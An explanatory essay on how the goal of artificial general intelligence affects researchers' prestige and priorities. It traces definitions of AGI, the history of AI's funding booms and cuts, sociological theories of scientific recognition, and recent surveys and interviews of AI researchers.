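# How the goal of artificial general intelligence shapes prestige and priorities among AI researchers

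## What do AGI, prestige and research priorities mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The ambition goes back to the Dartmouth College workshop of 1956, where AI began as a field, but the name came later. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from that laboratory, describes human-level AGI as "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations.

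The goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may bring esteem to the people who pursue it, draw effort towards some problems and away from others, and change who gets to judge the results. Some researchers think it distorts the field, for instance because a vague goal leads to bad science, while others think it has served the field well. They often use the same words in different senses, so it helps to clarify the terms before looking at the evidence.

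### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that using the labour market as the yardstick carries a judgement about what matters, since it ranks paid work above everything else people do with their minds. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

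Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would fit any machine at all. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards from it. The environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate. The agent's intelligence is then its expected reward, summed over all such environments, with simple environments counting for more:

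Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

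The formula gives heavy weight to breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. But the formula sets no passing score, and the score itself is only theoretical because nobody can compute K exactly.

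In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which grades a system on breadth and on how well it performs across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging". They thought "Competent" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, but placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

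### One system, three verdicts

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Soon afterwards, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither named a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a scholarly association devoted to the subject.

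Astra probably doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a machine to beat people at most valuable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at their own research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output by the standards they apply to human work, and Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came top with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, none of which met the group's standard for an employee. One small organisation is a limited sample of the economy, but a model that can't yet match its staff is hard to describe as beating people at most valuable work.

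On the ladder, Astra most likely still counts as "Emerging". Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with the "Competent" level and judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are "not yet general enough". Their report takes recent progress into account, including the proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September 2026. A rating reflects the minimum a system achieves over most tasks, so strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness elsewhere. Astra can therefore share a level with the ChatGPT of 2023 even though it scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The placing also rests on judgement, because Morris and colleagues supplied no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for scoring systems). Burnell and colleagues have since proposed testing ten mental faculties against a broad sample of adults,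 but they report large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The level's full name is "Emerging AGI", which gives people grounds for calling Astra an AGI even at this level.

Legg and Hutter's measure does not give a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is AGI. The closest evidence is perhaps ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra would outrank Deep Blue, but little else can be said with confidence.

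Other definitions would widen the range. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's article for *Scientific American*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, if clumsy. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, thinks it requires a machine that learns far more from far less reading. So a survey finding that researchers favour AGI, or a company's announcement that it is close, means little without a definition of the term.

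The goal has also begun to shift from AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly every field. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI but warns about who will control superintelligence. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology.

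### How scientists earn recognition

Prestige, or status, is the esteem that peers, employers, funders and the press grant to a researcher or to a kind of work. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described science as a sort of exchange in which researchers give away their findings by publishing them and receive recognition from their colleagues in return, such as a citation, a prize or a theorem named after them. Only the first discoverer gets this recognition, which is why scientists hurry and argue over who was first.

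In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton added that recognition goes disproportionately to scientists who are already eminent. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates by Harriet Zuckerman, who he later conceded should have been his co-author. When an eminent scientist and an obscure one publish together, or reach the same result separately, readers tend to credit the eminent one. Merton named the effect after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He saw some use in it, because a famous name helps readers choose among more papers than they could read. A paper from a famous laboratory will attract attention whatever goal the laboratory professes, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the laboratory's name for the effect of its goal.

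The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated scientific standing as a form of capital. In a 1975 essay on the scientific field, he argued that researchers gain authority among their competitors, who also judge their work, and can convert that authority into posts, budgets and influence. By the same reasoning, he argued that researchers concentrate on the questions established figures consider important, because success there brings the most recognition. If Bourdieu was right, a change in what leading researchers admire should, after some delay, change what everybody else works on.

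### How AI research is organised

Research priorities are the way a field divides its people, money, computing power and publication space among problems. In AI, much of this division happens at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers accept a minority of submitted papers. Most authors also post a preprint, a public version that needs no reviewer's approval, so they can become known for a result weeks before any reviewer has read it.

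AI researchers use benchmarks to compare and rank models. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores poorly reflect how models perform in real use, partly because test questions leak into training data, and that researchers keep competing for the top places because of the reputational and financial rewards. Benchmarks also favour whatever is easy to score. Hong and colleagues make this point about tasks that graders can check quickly, and the gaps that Burnell and colleagues found suggest that some abilities have hardly any benchmarks.

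The cost of computing also limits who can train the most capable models. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the rest comes from spending, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a rate that multiplies a budget more than nine-thousandfold in ten years. Few universities can afford this. Their researchers can test models that others have trained and study how they work, but a few companies, called frontier labs, now train the most capable ones. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

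These companies don't quite fit Merton's picture. In its charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and Burnell and colleagues observe that developers often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems. A laboratory that keeps its methods to itself can't earn credit by sharing them, so it has to win esteem through benchmark results, products, announcements and perhaps the ambition of its stated goal.

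### Promises that bind

That last possibility is the subject of the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a future technology attract money, people and legitimacy in the present. Harro van Lente described the central mechanism in *Promising Technology* (1993), and Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, surveyed the research in 2006. The mechanism starts when someone promises that a technology will do a certain thing. If enough funders and colleagues accept the promise, they put it on agendas and into budgets, and it becomes a requirement. Those who made it then have to show progress, and others join because they fear being left behind. The usual example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip and became a schedule that chip makers felt obliged to keep.

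*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies these ideas to two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett finds that both men deny making prophecies while making them, present AGI as the next step in history, and make their own kind of company seem indispensable. This close reading of two texts may well describe correctly how the promise is built, but it can't show whether any researcher changed their work in response.

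### The chain of claims

Together, these ideas suggest a causal chain in which the goal of AGI brings status to those who pursue it, status leads researchers to shift effort between problems, and that shift changes who is accountable to whom. Any one of these links could fail even if the others hold.

If pursuing AGI brings status, researchers who take it up should gain esteem, jobs and press attention that equally able colleagues with other aims do not. Surveys in which most researchers are indifferent to AGI, or think less of people who talk about it, would count against this, at least for esteem among peers. Investors and journalists may feel differently. Comparing frontier-lab staff with other researchers won't settle the question, because the labs hire people who were already prominent.

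The strongest evidence that prestige influences what researchers work on would be researchers who changed topic after the goal of AGI gained prestige, even though their funding had stayed the same. This evidence would not be conclusive, because researchers also change topic when a method starts to work. Large language models worked, and many people would have moved to them even if nobody had ever mentioned general intelligence.

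Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A researcher who leaves work on crop disease to build a frontier model no longer answers to farmers, who can tell whether a tool helps them, but to managers and investors, who measure success differently. The goal of AGI reduces accountability if it causes users or regulators to lose some of their power to check the work. If companies that aren't pursuing AGI treat users and regulators the same way, the goal is probably not the cause. The definition of AGI can also have legal consequences, since a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI has attached rights to its arrival.

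Money is the main rival to AGI as an explanation of prestige and priorities among AI researchers. Researchers may go to the frontier labs for the salaries and computing power, and executives may talk about AGI because investors like to hear it. Musser writes that the term AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Altman admits to "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which is possible only while somebody believes in the promise of AGI. Barkett considers the view that talk of inevitability props up company valuations and calls it incomplete rather than wrong.

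Cases where pay and prestige diverge could separate the two explanations. Work on advertising systems pays well but brings little scientific fame. Academics sometimes adopt the goal of AGI without a company salary. The AGI enthusiasts of the 1990s had neither money nor standing; Goertzel told Musser that people thought you were "a nutcase". If the goal gained esteem only after it attracted investment, money is probably the main explanation. The two explanations are unlikely to separate cleanly, though, because Bourdieu's conversion also runs in reverse. Standing attracts money, which buys the computing power behind the results that bring more standing.

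## When has aiming at general intelligence helped or hurt a researcher's reputation?

The founders of AI said openly that they wanted machines with the full range of human intelligence, and their careers did not suffer for it. By 2000, a researcher who said the same thing risked looking like a crank. Since about 2023, the goal has been respectable again. The goal itself changed little, so the main candidates for explaining these swings are technical results, money and the standing of the people who took it up.

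### Dartmouth and the early predictions

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

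The proposers had few results to show, but two of them had impressive records. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had shared responsibility for designing the IBM 701, a large computer already in wide use. But according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, who heard the idea first, was unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. The foundation eventually paid about half of what the proposers had asked for.

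ARPA (later DARPA), the research agency of the US Defense Department, provided much more money in the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, believed in funding people rather than projects, so leaders such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy could spend their grants more or less as they liked. The predictions became bolder. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

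### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

AI funding tightened first in the United States, for political reasons. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. Congress wasn't judging AI, but the rule hurt the field because its leaders had relied on open-ended grants.

In a 1973 report to Britain's science funders, Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, attacked the ambition itself. He saw some value in automating particular industrial tasks and in computer models of the brain, but he condemned the work in between, on general-purpose robots, for missing its "grandiose objectives". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on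 a real one. McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had recognised this from the beginning. He was right, since the Dartmouth proposal warns that trying every possible answer is inefficient, but researchers hadn't solved the problem. Lighthill also passed on a suggestion that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. After the report, AI research in Britain survived at only a few universities.

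The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the American cuts on his colleagues' promises. Their first proposals to DARPA had been far too optimistic, and because they felt unable to offer less the next time, "they promised more". Moravec recalled that some DARPA staff wanted to teach the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of two million dollars a year to almost nothing. The promises had become requirements, as van Lente described, but the researchers could not meet them. DARPA cancelled one contract with Carnegie Mellon University because its speech system understood English only if the speaker used a particular word order. Companies later built successful products on the team's techniques.

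The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was an "AI winter" in the 1970s. Membership of the main American interest group for AI was 1,241 in 1973, about twice the 1969 level, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. This growth is compatible with the funding cuts, which hit a few large laboratories. People seem to have kept joining the field while its most ambitious aim lost credibility. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher of the founding generation, described a major shift from general problem-solving programs to "performance programs", each competent in one narrow area. He thought the field was about to turn back toward general programs.

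In the 1980s, narrow programs made AI fashionable again. Companies bought expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and by 1985 they were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project revived some of the larger ambition, with goals such as casual conversation. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project missed its targets. By the early 1990s, many researchers had found that they could raise more money and sell more software if they avoided the words "artificial intelligence", according to Wikipedia's *AI effect*.

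### The neglect of neural networks

The field's leaders had also turned away from neural networks, the method behind today's AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early neural network called the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It adjusts the weights after each error. Rosenblatt thought that perceptrons might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, so he was about as ambitious as the Dartmouth group.

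In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of this kind has severe limits. The simplest example is a machine that should output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it must output "yes" for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. It must output "no" when both are off, so θ ≥ 0, and "no" when both are on, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But the first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ ≥ 0, so no choice of weights and threshold can satisfy all four.

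A second layer removes this limit, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to train one. Neural networks then attracted little funding until the mid-1980s. Paul Werbos described a workable training method, backpropagation, in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. It became famous only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published on it in 1986. Neural networks went out of fashion again before Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

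Prestige probably explains part of the delay. Minsky was a leader of the rival approach, which programmed machines to manipulate symbols, and many readers took a book about simple networks as a verdict on all networks. But the proofs were correct, and the computers of 1975 could not have produced the results of 2012 no matter who received the grants. So the field may have lost about a decade on the training method, rather than forty years. Prestige influenced the choice of method here, but the goal of general intelligence is not to blame, because both camps shared it. StationLM's *The Last Invention* records Hinton's own rule, which is to keep an unpopular idea "until you understand why it's wrong".

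### How AGI got its name

In 2005 Nilsson published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nilsson first required programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only that they be able to automate those jobs, since many would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. A measurable target might have made the goal look more serious. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), published in the same magazine issue, said that no one in AI claimed to cover anything like the range of abilities that Turing's test stands for.

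Nilsson thought that a concern for "respectability" had made researchers timid. Colleagues told him that researchers shouldn't risk AI's reputation now that it had finally made solid progress. Santilli, who writes about AGI on a personal website, reproduces this passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston felt much the same. All four had secure reputations by then, so they could complain with little risk. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), by contrast, says the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. Both accounts can be true if researchers kept the ambition but stopped mentioning it in their papers.

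The first paper to use the term AGI, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), warns that military production run entirely by advanced AI would destabilise a confrontation between equals, because each side would feel pressure to rearm before the other. The term did not catch on. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives and chose AGI, suggested by Legg, a former employee.

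Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. He decided against it partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to everyone else in the field, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds. "AGI" was close to the field's accepted name and echoed the "general intelligence" that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

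Mainstream AI researchers remained unconvinced. Talking about AGI in those years "would put you on the lunatic fringe", according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. Goertzel (2007) complained of "distressingly little research" on systems that reflect, learn and adapt, but also noted several workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream AI conferences. Andrew Ng, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, remembers helping to organise one at NeurIPS, when the subject was controversial and only a very small group of deep learning researchers worked on it. Outside such workshops, AGI researchers had to rely on recognition from people who shared their interests. They held an annual AGI conference from 2008, and Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize from an institute interested in the same subject.

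### DeepMind, OpenAI and ChatGPT

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Their first business plan was to "build the world's first artificial general intelligence", according to Legg in a conversation quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Shane Legg*. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how candidates reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Recruiting this way favours people who already like the goal, or at least don't mind the ridicule. By 2023 about 600 employees, a quarter of the staff, had joined an AGI group that Legg started there, but given how the company hired, this doesn't show that working at DeepMind changed anyone's mind.

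Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and its founders included Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students on Hinton's winning team. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought the founders insane for announcing that they would work on AGI. He said an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory had messaged reporters to call such talk ridiculous. His account should be read with some caution, because successful founders like to tell stories of early scorn.

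According to Ng, entrepreneurs and "business titans" talked AGI up so much in the early years of the deep learning boom that many respectable scientists avoided the subject. Ng compares this to cold fusion, where even responsible scientists risked their reputations by discussing the subject after years of disappointed hopes.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months most of the scorn for pursuing AGI had gone. In 2023, Microsoft researchers said GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* found the term appearing more often in press releases and computer science papers. Legg had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, used to dismiss that forecast. "Both of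 them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg told TIME. In 2023 both changed their minds and expected human-level AI within five to 20 years.

Prominent AI researchers now appear alongside Goertzel at the AGI Conference. The 2026 speakers include Bengio, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Are you feeling it?*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025), a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade, recalls watching the idea of AGI "bubble up from the backwaters".

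### From AGI to superintelligence

Company leaders began to move away from the term AGI soon after it became respectable. In the 2024 essay that Barkett analysed, Amodei wrote that he disliked the term and preferred "powerful AI". Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and told CNBC that August that AGI was "not a super useful term". Sutskever had already left OpenAI to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta and Microsoft both set up teams with "superintelligence" in their names in 2025. In a passage that Mind Matters News quotes, Heaven called superintelligence the "hot new flavor" and thought companies had introduced it because talk of AGI was becoming commonplace.

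In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived, but according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Once an executive can claim AGI on those terms, the term no longer distinguishes one laboratory from another. OpenAI also had a contractual reason to be careful about using the term, because its agreement with Microsoft tied certain rights to AGI.

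A simpler explanation is that the goal became more ambitious as the systems improved. The larger ambition dates back at least to the Dartmouth proposal, which included a section on machines that improve themselves. Moravec's description of proposals that each had to promise more than the last could apply again, but the companies have far stronger results than the laboratories of 1973 did.

### Results, money and standing

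Merton's work on recognition suggests that a goal should gain esteem when eminent people adopt it, and an episode from 2005 fits this well. That March, newspapers from the *New York Times* to the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that a new company would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Kassan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of the pursuit of human-level AI, attributes the coverage to the company's founder, Jeff Hawkins, who had become rich and respected by inventing the PalmPilot, a handheld computer. Goertzel's circle had much the same goal that year but met mostly disdain.

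But the goal lost credibility in the 1970s even though some of the most honoured people in computing still supported it. Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969, McCarthy in 1971, and Allen Newell and Simon in 1975. Their eminence protected their own reputations but did much less for younger researchers who wanted to work on the same thing.

Money explains some of the changes better. British funding returned on a large scale in 1983 because the government wanted to answer Japan's Fifth Generation project, and nobody had to refute Lighthill first. The researchers who hid the name of their field in the 1990s also did so because they wanted funding. Money explains the recent revival less well. Investment did come before esteem, but Hinton and Bengio worked in a field full of corporate money for a decade without accepting Legg's forecast. And if Ng remembers correctly, the enthusiasm of rich backers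 at first made scientists more wary of AGI. But the money did allow DeepMind and OpenAI to continue without their colleagues' approval.

The best explanation is probably how technical results compared with what people had promised or expected. AI was making progress in the 1970s, but its leaders had promised far more. In 2023, the results exceeded what even Hinton and Bengio had expected. The kind of result also mattered. Ten years of success with images and games had not made AGI respectable, but a program that could talk about almost anything looked general.

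Researchers' reputations also affected how widely word spread that AGI was possible. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, claims that the people most vocal about existential risks from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. The claim isn't based on measurement, but part of it is plausible. To warn the public about AGI, Hinton and Bengio also had to say it was possible, and people believed them more readily than they had believed Legg, who had been making the same forecast for two decades.

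## Which researchers value the goal today?

We can't infer what thousands of other researchers think from two famous converts, Hinton and Bengio. In surveys from 2024 and early 2025, about half of AI researchers considered AGI inevitable, but most prioritized something else when they had to choose. Enthusiasm for AGI seems greatest in the frontier labs, although the best evidence for that is only 25 interviews.

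### Expecting AGI and wanting it

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which comes from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The belief extends beyond companies. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so more than a third of this group must have agreed, even if everyone else did.

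But people can think AGI is inevitable without wanting it, and the questionnaire didn't define AGI. Answers to other questions give some evidence of what respondents wanted. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want the fastest possible development of AI and, according to Tech Brew (2025), to see more benefits than risks. But only 29% of the whole sample wanted the fastest possible development, and about 40% opposed it. Even if all of that 29% thought AGI inevitable, at least two-fifths of the respondents who did were not in favour of the fastest possible development. The team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. That wording is a little strong, since almost half the sample did not agree that AGI is inevitable.

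O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk, such as human extinction. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were each more common. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the question allowed only one main worry. Someone could think extinction is a serious possibility and still worry more about fraud next year. Adding the answers about controlling AI, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment raises the share to about a tenth.

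A lack of fear is also a poor guide to how much researchers value AGI, since its keenest supporters may be the least afraid. Worry about hype may be a better guide. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. A majority of the whole sample also thought that the technology industry has too much influence on research priorities. They may respect AGI as a scientific problem but resent the companies that have taken it over.

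The survey's main weakness is that few people replied. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 4.3% of the people invited gave usable answers. Of the respondents, 51% called AGI inevitable, but if 40% of the others would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be between 40% and 41%. The survey was also offered only in English. It is still good evidence that researchers disagree widely, because more than a thousand people took each side of the question, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

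### What researchers would put first

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, came closer to asking researchers whether they value the goal. The 475 respondents to its survey had to choose between designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and pursuing AGI directly. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 77% chose the first option and 23% the second.

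Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper that urges researchers to stop treating AGI as their north star, takes the result as support for that view, but the question's wording weakens that support. Hardly anyone would reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and the two options don't exclude each other, since a frontier lab could say that it is trying to build AGI with that balance. Perhaps the more surprising finding is that almost a quarter of respondents chose AGI over such an attractive alternative.

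The sample also leans towards universities. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted similar numbers, the 77% is a share of a few hundred people at most, who chose to answer because the subject interested or annoyed them.

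Other answers suggest that most of these researchers tolerate the goal. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82% thought any AGI built by a private company should be under public control. 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. So a respondent could doubt the labs would succeed, prefer to work on something else, and still oppose stopping them. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha reports that 74% said hype was driving research. If they are right, the majority's views may have limited influence on what the field does.

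An earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted. The same team's 2022 survey had put that date 13 years later. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the series because it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and because the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Forecasts also don't show whether researchers look forward to such machines. But the 13-year change between the two surveys, with ChatGPT's release in between, suggests that researchers' expectations respond quickly to technical results.

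### Frontier labs and universities

None of these surveys reached enough frontier-lab staff to describe them separately. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some of these staff about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This subject is narrower than AGI, since a researcher could want AGI and still doubt that it will come about this way, or that machines would then improve explosively.

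Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The team found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. So even the academics had mostly shown some interest in self-improving AI or something close to it, and a researcher who never thinks about the subject, such as a professor working on medical imaging, had little chance of being in the sample.

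Everyone who worked at a frontier lab said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the risks themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that these discussions were "encouraged by the top" and included colleagues who did not believe in AGI, whereas academics feared losing funding if they raised the subject. A PhD student said that researchers who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the stigma that Legg and Goertzel met in the 2000s apparently remained at universities in 2025.

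A professor in the study explained academic scepticism as a habit of the profession: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." AAAI points to the field's history. After several rounds of over-promising and disappointment, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. These explanations fit together, since researchers who remember their field's failed predictions will tend to respect people who find fault with new ones.

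Participants mentioned a selection effect as one explanation for the difference between labs and universities, with "deep believers" often leaving academia for the frontier labs. Salvaggio describes a similar filter among students, who rarely train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, his own account of the interviews, that the labs also offer enormous salaries and research budgets. A sceptic who needs computing power might therefore accept the same job as a believer in AGI.

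Some lab researchers thought instead that experience had convinced them. One said that people inside the labs remembered how AI had looked two and four years earlier, and which arguments against further progress had turned out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that the labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than reviewers.

The incentive to exaggerate probably explains company announcements better than it explains these interviews, because the participants were anonymous and had less to gain from impressing anyone. They could still have absorbed their employers' claims. It is harder to tell whether lab researchers were already convinced when they joined or became convinced by seeing the work. If seeing the work were enough to convince people, the four former lab employees should have remained convinced after they left, but they had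 mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automated AI research. This is weak evidence, because the group is very small and people who lose faith in a project are more likely to leave it. A better test would interview the same researchers before they join a lab and again two years later.

O'Donovan and colleagues start from an older idea in the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. The lab staff in the interviews seem to contradict this, since those nearest to the newest systems were the most confident about where those systems were heading. But people can be close to a technology through using it as well as through developing it. A hospital researcher who watches a model fail on real patients may come away with more doubts than an engineer who watches its test scores rise.

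Labs and universities also don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics. One professor told Field and colleagues that there was no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One lab researcher objected to the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts include some doubt about explosive growth. Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position on the path ahead expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

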